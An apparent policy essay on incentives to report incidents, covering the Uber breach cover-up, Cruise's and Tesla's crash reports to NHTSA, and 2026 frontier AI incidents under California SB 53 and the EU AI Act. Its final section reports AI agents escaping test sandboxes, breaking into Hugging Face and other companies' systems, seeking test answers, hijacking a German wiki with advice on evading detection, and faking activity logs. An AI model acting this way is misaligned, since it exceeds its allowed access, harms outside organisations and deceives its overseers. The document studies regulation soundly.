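In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief and a former federal prosecutor, had testified to the FTC ten days before the hackers contacted the company.

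Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements promising secrecy and falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber told neither the FTC nor the drivers. A new chief executive arrived in 2017, learned what had happened and made it public that November. Uber settled with the states for $148 million in 2018.

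A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of actively concealing someone else's felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next such defendant should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

Sullivan argued that the agreement authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court rejected this argument, which resembles the one about the working password in the payroll example.

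Personal liability changes the calculation because managers don't bear all of a company's costs. Suppose revealing a breach would cost a company $20 million, and a concealed breach has a 10% chance of coming out anyway. A fine on the company would have to reach $180 million to make reporting worthwhile. But the executive who decides may stand to lose only a $200,000 bonus, so a personal penalty equivalent to $1.8 million would be enough. The prospect of prison and the end of a career may well be that severe. A fine on the company may barely affect the executive, since shareholders pay it, perhaps years after the executive has left.

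Prosecuting individuals also gives their colleagues a reason to cooperate with prosecutors. An Uber lawyer who had worked on the agreement testified against Sullivan in return for immunity. Such prosecutions can create some of the same mistrust within a company that leniency creates within a cartel.

The Uber conviction has limits as a model. Misprision requires knowledge of the felony and an act of concealment, so an executive who only stays silent doesn't commit it, and one who never learns of a breach is at even less risk. Personal liability could therefore make executives less willing to look for breaches. It could also make them report everything, because they are punished for an omission while the company bears the consequences of a needless report. It may also punish the wrong person. According to evidence at the trial, Sullivan had told Uber's then chief executive about the breach,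 but prosecutors charged no other executive. If only security chiefs face prison, their superiors can still press them to stay silent.

No study appears to have measured whether security chiefs reported more breaches after the verdict.

### Whether breach notices reduce harm

People who learn that a company has lost their data can change passwords, freeze their credit and watch their bank statements. Companies that expect to have to notify people of breaches may also invest more in security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether these benefits appeared in practice. American states had adopted breach-notice laws at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare identity theft complaints to the FTC in states with and without a law.

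"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. The paper also cites an estimate that breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so the laws may have prevented about 2% of all identity theft. If losses fall in proportion, that would have saved up to about $1.2 billion of the $56 billion that identity theft cost in 2005.

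The estimate was unstable. A 2008 draft that covered fewer years found a reduction of 2%, according to the security expert Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, but the effect was not statistically significant. A post on Adam Shostack's blog objected to a headline saying that the laws did not work, because the data may have been too poor to show an effect. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the question as far from settled.

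FTC complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. Someone who gets a breach letter may check their accounts and report a theft they would have missed. The laws could then increase complaints even while reducing theft, in which case the true benefit is larger than 6.1%. An average also conceals differences among the laws. Some require notice to a regulator and some let customers sue, according to an article described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. The letters help only if people act on them, which becomes less likely as they receive more letters about breaches that never hurt them.

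## Crashes of driverless and driver-assisted cars

A company may be the only one that knows it had a data breach, while a car crash usually leaves damage and witnesses. But this evidence often doesn't show whether software was driving, and the best record of that may be on the carmaker's servers. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes of driverless and driver-assisted cars. The order is older than any of the frontier AI laws, and it has already led to a criminal case over a report that left out the worst part of a crash.

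### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls the speed, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), as sold to customers, is a driver assistance system.

Only companies that NHTSA names have to report. There are currently 106 of them, including carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and fleet operators. Private owners have no duty. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, the deadline depends on the crash:

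| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an inflated air bag, or a collision involving a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. But in its published safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, according to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

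NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation for each day that a report is missing, incomplete or untruthful, with a cap of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, one missing report would take almost 14 years to reach the cap, but 100 could reach it in 50 days. A company that hid a single crash for a year could be fined up to $10.2 million. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, reporting would be the less expensive choice on average only if revealing the crash cost about $1.1 million or less.

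The rules were stricter before June 2025. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update those reports on the tenth day. Robotaxi companies had to report every crash, however small. Several companies often had to report the same crash, and a company with nothing to report had to confirm that every month. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency's own follow-up often began days later.

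NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year under the new rules, including updates, and estimates that each takes two hours, or about $250 of staff time. Because filing costs so little and fines are so high, companies would be expected to report any crash they are unsure about. Few crashes are doubtful, though, because reporting depends on facts such as whether an air bag inflated. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, explains that the agency chose a broad, objective definition of a crash to limit judgment calls.

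Many of the less useful reports were filed because the reporting trigger was too broad. Robotaxi companies had to report minor bumps even when another driver had hit their stationary car, and these reports seldom helped investigators. NHTSA eliminated many of them by narrowing the trigger, without reducing the fines. In the May notice, it kept the 2025 rules unchanged, and it plans to add them to its permanent regulations. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

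### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

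The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. It then filed a one-day report that left out the dragging, although the form required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. The ten-day report of October 11 also omitted it, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

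California's regulators at first saw less than NHTSA did. The original video segment ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not share the footage of the woman under the car, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's license after regulators called its cars a danger to the public. Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024).

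The fines came in 2024 and were much smaller:

| Authority | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Settled allegations of a cover-up |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | At least two years of extra reports on operations, software and traffic violations |
| Justice Department | $500,000 | Three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, or roughly $2,200 for each of the 950 cars. If each car could have earned $100 a day in fares, Cruise would have lost as much by keeping the fleet idle for 22 days. When NHTSA reissued its order in April 2025, the list of companies that had to report included General Motors but no longer Cruise, which suggests that little was left of the business.

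Losing the license was a much larger consequence for Cruise than the fines, but it was not purely a penalty for silence. Regulators called the cars dangerous, and they might have done so even if Cruise had reported the dragging at once. To the extent that Cruise lost the license because of the crash itself, the next company has a reason to hide a similar crash. The loss works as a nondisclosure penalty, far above the statutory fines, to the extent that it was a response to Cruise misleading regulators. Other companies will see it as a reason to disclose only if they believe that regulators would have treated Cruise more gently had it been honest.

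### Incomplete reports

The omission is hard to explain as a weighing of the penalty against the chance of being caught. NHTSA had the full video before it received the written report, so discovery was close to 100% certain, and even a small penalty should have made honesty the better choice. Employees may have assumed that the video was enough, or they may have worried more about what the public would read than about what NHTSA knew. But Cruise accepted a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, which is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake.

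An incomplete report can do more harm than a missing one. If Cruise had filed nothing, NHTSA would have known that a report was overdue, but a completed form looks like compliance and gives officials less reason to ask questions. Omissions are also harder to find. Someone had to compare Cruise's report with a record of what the car did. Comparing two lists of cases, as Massachusetts did with amputations, would not have revealed the omission, because the crash would have been on both lists.

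Cruise later amended four other reports after reviewing its past reports and finding that these lacked necessary details about its software's part in a crash. The four crashes were at low speed and caused no severe injuries. An outsider who knew only that each crash had a report would have had no reason to look further.

In one respect, however, an incomplete report is riskier for a company than no report. A company that files nothing faces daily civil fines under the order, while Cruise's misleading report brought a criminal charge. This difference may encourage a company to file nothing if it thinks nobody else will connect the crash to its software. The monthly confirmations that NHTSA abolished in 2025 probably discouraged this. A company that hid its only crash of the month had to state falsely that it had nothing to report, whereas now it can file nothing.

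NHTSA's fine also shows a weakness of daily penalties, which stay small if an omission comes to light within weeks, however serious it is. The dragging was missing from the first report for 31 days and from the second for 23. At the current maximum rate, those 54 days come to $1.505 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid. The match may be a coincidence, since the settlement also covered Cruise's other reports and the consent order doesn't show how the fine was calculated.

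Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings, sharing privileged documents and parting with the employees responsible. Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating, so the credit rewarded help given after detection. Leniency programs for polluters and cartels offer the most to companies that come forward earlier.

### Tesla's late reports

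On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and attributed the timing to a problem with its data collection, which it says it has fixed.

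NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in September 2025, lists 123 reports that may have been late. It also mentions allegations that customers had told Tesla about other crashes involving its software, which Tesla may not have reported. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA asked about system outages, faulty communication modules and a backlog of "older data" that Tesla had begun to search for reportable crashes. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that had killed four people and been covered by a newspaper.

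If NHTSA found that all 123 reports were late and treated them as one related series, the fines could reach the $139.4 million cap in 41 days. The cap is more than 90 times what Cruise paid NHTSA. Tesla sent an initial response on November 21, 2025, and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity", according to its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). The request appears to be the latest public document in the inquiry, and NHTSA does not seem to have announced a finding or a fine.

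The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of a crash, so a report filed months after the crash may still be on time. The order defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, news stories, complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. Unread crash data on Tesla's servers would probably count. For reports that Tesla attributed to an internal data review, NHTSA asked both when Tesla first received notice and when the first employee learned of the crash. The gap between those dates could matter a great deal, as a similar gap did when Irish regulators fined Twitter for reporting a breach late.

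One fatal crash shows how such delays may hold back safety improvements. It happened on November 28, 2023, when poor visibility impaired the car's cameras, and Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. If Tesla learned of the crash only in June, better crash data could have allowed it to start that work seven months earlier.

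A large fine for the batch could also discourage companies from searching old data, since Tesla could have left the backlog alone. As with late injury reports to OSHA, fining companies much less when they come forward themselves would reduce this problem.

### Why raw counts cannot rank companies

Robotaxi companies normally monitor every crash in their fleets, as NHTSA assumes when it estimates their paperwork. A carmaker that sells driver-assisted cars to the public knows much less about its cars' crashes. If the cars transmit crash data, it can learn of a crash within minutes. If they don't, it has to wait for a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and those may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

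Three imaginary carmakers show how much this affects the counts:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 400 | 40 |
| Share the company learns about | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Reports filed | 180 | 40 | 36 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

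Company A files the most reports, although its cars crash half as often per mile as the others. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have urged NHTSA to collect mileage data, which the order does not require. This would help to compare A with C, because both learn of the same share of their crashes. But B learns of a smaller share, so it would look by far the safest, although its cars crash twice as often as A's.

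The senators' letter notes that even in cars that transmit data, a severe crash can destroy the transmitter, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. A company that relies on its own data may therefore miss some of the worst crashes. This makes it important how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its vehicle data don't confirm, which NHTSA's October letter also addresses. The order requires a report based on the allegation alone, but a company that waits for its own data to confirm the allegation may never file one.

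Duplicate reports inflate the counts. A robotaxi's operator, its manufacturer and the developer of its software might each have reported the same crash, sometimes with different details. NHTSA warns on its data page that the totals in some charts can exceed the number of crashes. Since June 2025, one report per crash has been enough unless another company has materially different information. This change and the narrower reporting trigger both reduce the number of reports, so a fall after that date doesn't show that the cars became safer.

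NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. It can serve that purpose even if hundreds of similar crashes go unreported, because a few detailed reports may reveal a defect. For example, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of FSD crashes in poor visibility.

People outside the agency often can't use the reports in this way, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports continuing the order but objects to withholding these details, especially the narratives.

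Secrecy can encourage reporting, as it probably did among Danish air traffic controllers. But those controllers often reported events that nobody else would have, while police and witnesses may already know a good deal about a car crash. If the company's narrative is public, they can notice if it left something out. Cruise omitted the dragging from the narrative section of the form, and a company could now ask NHTSA to keep that section from the public.

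### The advantage of knowing less

If company B installed transmitters and learned about 90% of its crashes, its reports would rise from 40 to 360 a year without any change in safety. Journalists might call its cars the most dangerous on the road, NHTSA might open an investigation, and injured people would have more evidence for lawsuits. B can avoid these consequences by not installing transmitters, like a company that avoids auditing itself. The order's definition of notice makes it risky for a company to ignore information it already has, but the order doesn't require cars to transmit crash data.

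Carmakers also need data to improve their software, and Tesla uses crash statistics to advertise FSD, so few seem likely to remove transmitters just to avoid filing reports that cost $250 each. They may be more tempted to neglect the dull work of labeling crashes and matching them with records of which system was on. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this "could have led to under-reporting". There is no public evidence that Tesla left the limits in place on purpose, but a company that must report only the crashes it knows about has less reason to fix such limits quickly.

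NHTSA could reduce this advantage by requiring every car with such a system to record and transmit the same basic facts about a crash. It would still need police reports to learn about crashes that destroy the transmitter, and the reports would also let it estimate how many crashes each company misses.

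## Frontier AI incidents of 2026 under American and European law

NHTSA's crash order depends on facts that a mechanic or a police officer can check, such as whether an air bag inflated, while the laws on frontier AI depend on harder judgments, such as whether a model deceived its developer. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organizations' computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. California's emergency office said the state's law did not require a report of it. OpenAI disclosed that incident within days of Hugging Face's announcement but did not disclose another for weeks.

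### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later, so of the three, only California's law applied to the incidents of 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has four categories:

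1. **Weights.** Someone copies, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a death or injury results.
2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
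3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, which causes a death or injury.
4. **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can cover a near miss. If a frontier developer's agent had overwritten the payroll records in the earlier example, the developer would have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a possible catastrophe.

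| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

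California and Illinois require developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires yearly outside audits from 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

New York set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90% before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If the chance of detection is 10%, reporting is now worthwhile only when it costs less than about $111,000, down from about $1.1 million before the cut.

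California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the law lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue therefore has to report but faces no penalty under the law if it doesn't.

SB 53 makes reporting an incident less risky for developers by exempting reports from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. BillTrack50 notes that Illinois has added exemptions to its own freedom of information law. On California's short form, a developer gives the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but officials don't have to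 review those reports.

Developers may be less likely to report doubtful incidents if they have to explain why each one qualifies. A listed company can tell investors about a cyberattack under Item 8.01 without admitting that it was material, but a developer that reports an incident under the deception category has to say, in effect, that its model deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

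### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and must describe any corrective measures. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it.

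OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets some reporting deadlines. These are five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Signatories also agree to track relevant information throughout a model's life, including before its release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That commitment makes it harder for a developer to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

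Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the chance of detection were 10%, a fine of that size would make reporting worthwhile even if it cost the company about €67 million. The Commission may fine much less. Ireland fined Twitter under 1% of the maximum for its late breach notice, and with a fine of 1% of €600 million, reporting would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about €670,000.

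The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned this power on September 11 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market even briefly could cost a developer more than a fine, much as losing its license hurt Cruise more than the penalties did.

### Three incidents at OpenAI

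In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters that normally stop them and confined them to an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents using its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

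Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It informed law enforcement and published an account on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, though its co-founder Clement Delangue said in a post quoted by DW that the company suspected a frontier AI lab. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21. The day before, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

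Two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated with OpenAI's permission, and their report came out in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI confined the investigation to June 26 through July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

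The restriction on dates mattered because the next two incidents to become public had begun in May. In one, OpenAI's agents had permission only to read DseWiki, an old German programming website. According to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), they found a way to write on it and left about 18,000 posts, sharing answers and advice on getting around restrictions and avoiding detection by humans. In the other, agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information.

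| | Hugging Face | German website | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | June and July | May and June | May |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face, July 16 | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 | Outside researchers, September 11 |
| When OpenAI spoke | July 21 | September 5 | By September 18 |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Probably, by September 7 | No formal report by September 18 |

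Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German incident. On September 7, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Three news agencies connected this statement with the German website: Reuters, as relayed by The Next Web; EFE, in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026); and Belga, in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

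The Commission had newly confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident. For the German website, Euractiv only linked to its own earlier article on the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Regnier used that phrase when he confirmed receiving the report, which Euractiv may have taken to mean the earlier one about Hugging Face. The news agencies' account seems more likely to be right, so OpenAI had probably reported the German incident by September 7.

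It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident on time. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly. OpenAI might have told the Commission early but delayed telling the public, or it might have told both only after the story broke. The code of practice may not give a clear deadline for this incident either. As The Next Web notes, nobody stole anything and there was no measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the 15-day limit clearly applies.

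### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

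SB 53 covers unreleased models, since it applies to a frontier model from the start of its training and the reporting form specifically mentions internal use. But nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the incident categories for model weights, catastrophe and loss of control. That leaves the deception category, which has several elements.

One legal requirement is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena examined this requirement in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They could have been using every available means to solve a task without trying to mislead anyone. The faked logs and secret messages that METR's investigation later described make deception much more likely, particularly if the agents falsified logs that OpenAI used to monitor them.

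The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED's report that the law excludes this kind of evaluation seems too broad. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the condition. A company doesn't have to report that its model falsified logs in a test designed to see whether it would, but it is much less obvious that the exclusion applies when a model falsifies logs during a hacking test.

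The hardest condition to meet is showing that catastrophic risk materially increased. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident meets it, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in losses. But the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and both happened here, though not on a catastrophic scale. An attack on a real company by hundreds of agents working together could reasonably change an expert's estimate of what a later group might do, but the law doesn't define how large an increase in risk counts as material.

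Based on the evidence now public, the incident probably meets the first two conditions, but the third is open to dispute. METR's report came out after Snow testified, and his office doesn't appear to have published an analysis of each condition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

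Requiring every condition to hold greatly weakens the penalty. Suppose a developer's lawyers see an 80% chance that a court would find deception, a 70% chance that it would reject the evaluation exclusion, and a 20% chance that it would find materially increased risk. If these chances are independent, the event has about an 11% chance of being reportable. With a $1 million penalty and a 10% detection probability, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs about $12,000 or less, compared with $111,000 for an event that is certainly reportable.

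The office's testimony may also affect the next case, because a developer with a similar incident can now cite an official who said that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. If its lawyers lower the last estimate from 20% to 2%, the limit falls to about $1,200.

Developers may still file reports despite those low limits. If confidentiality reduced the cost of a doubtful report to a few thousand dollars in legal fees, the 11% chance would justify filing. But a developer that fears leaks, investigations or an admission it may regret would put the cost much higher.

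Arnold and Llerena object to this trigger because deciding whether an event is reportable can require the information a report should supply. Officials can't tell from a summary whether agents deceived their developer, and they may never receive the summary if the developer decides there was no deception.

### Whether the EU's duty covers tests

The difficulty under EU law is whether the reporting duty applies before a company sells a model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Because of this exemption, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

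By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason to think it was reportable is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that this model is available in Europe, so OpenAI has a duty to report serious incidents involving it. This argument may depend on dates, however. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to DW, but the test began in June, so Sol may also have been unreleased for part of the test.

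The exemption for laboratory work doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how this applies when a model escapes from a contained environment and affects real systems. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test. But laboratory work is presumably exempt because it stays in the laboratory, and the agents reached a company that had never agreed to take part.

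The Commission may also be able to avoid the dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

If the exemption covers escapes by unreleased models, the duty to report will be weakest in the cases where reports would be most useful. Developers usually have more capable models in the laboratory than on the market, and they sometimes test them with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did. A developer that used only unreleased models in its riskiest tests, even for purely scientific reasons, could argue that it never had to report an escape.

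Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the models involved in the German website incident were on the market. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach appears to be the gravest of the three. The RubyGems case fits that suggestion, though OpenAI may also have had too little evidence of harm to think it had to report. If OpenAI did report the German incident, its interpretation was broad enough to include a case without measurable damage.

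### Other companies and official inquiries

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to its own *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, but found no attempt to conceal it. If that finding is right, the deception category did not apply, and neither did the others, because no deaths or injuries were reported.

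In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. Google acknowledged in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. His office, not the Office of Emergency Services, decides whether to sue under SB 53, so it could take a different view of what triggers the reporting requirement. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering, among other things, how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If they don't follow it, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation,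 whether or not the incident was reportable. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

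On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Neither company has been fined so far.

Both companies had apparently told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to an official quoted on July 31 in the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The inquiries may be justified, since a regulator shouldn't ignore a serious breach just because the company reported it. But they place a further burden on companies that reveal incidents and not on those that stay silent. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. The AI Office could reduce the problem by visibly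 treating companies better for reporting early, as American prosecutors do with cartel members.

### What OpenAI proposed

On August 21, OpenAI called for a stronger version of SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

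A monitoring requirement would make it harder for developers to avoid the reporting duty by not looking for incidents, but officials would still have to check that the monitoring was adequate.

The requirement could also help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could become a "moat" protecting established developers from newer ones, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage companies often could not. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and keeping that threshold for the new rules would weaken the objection.

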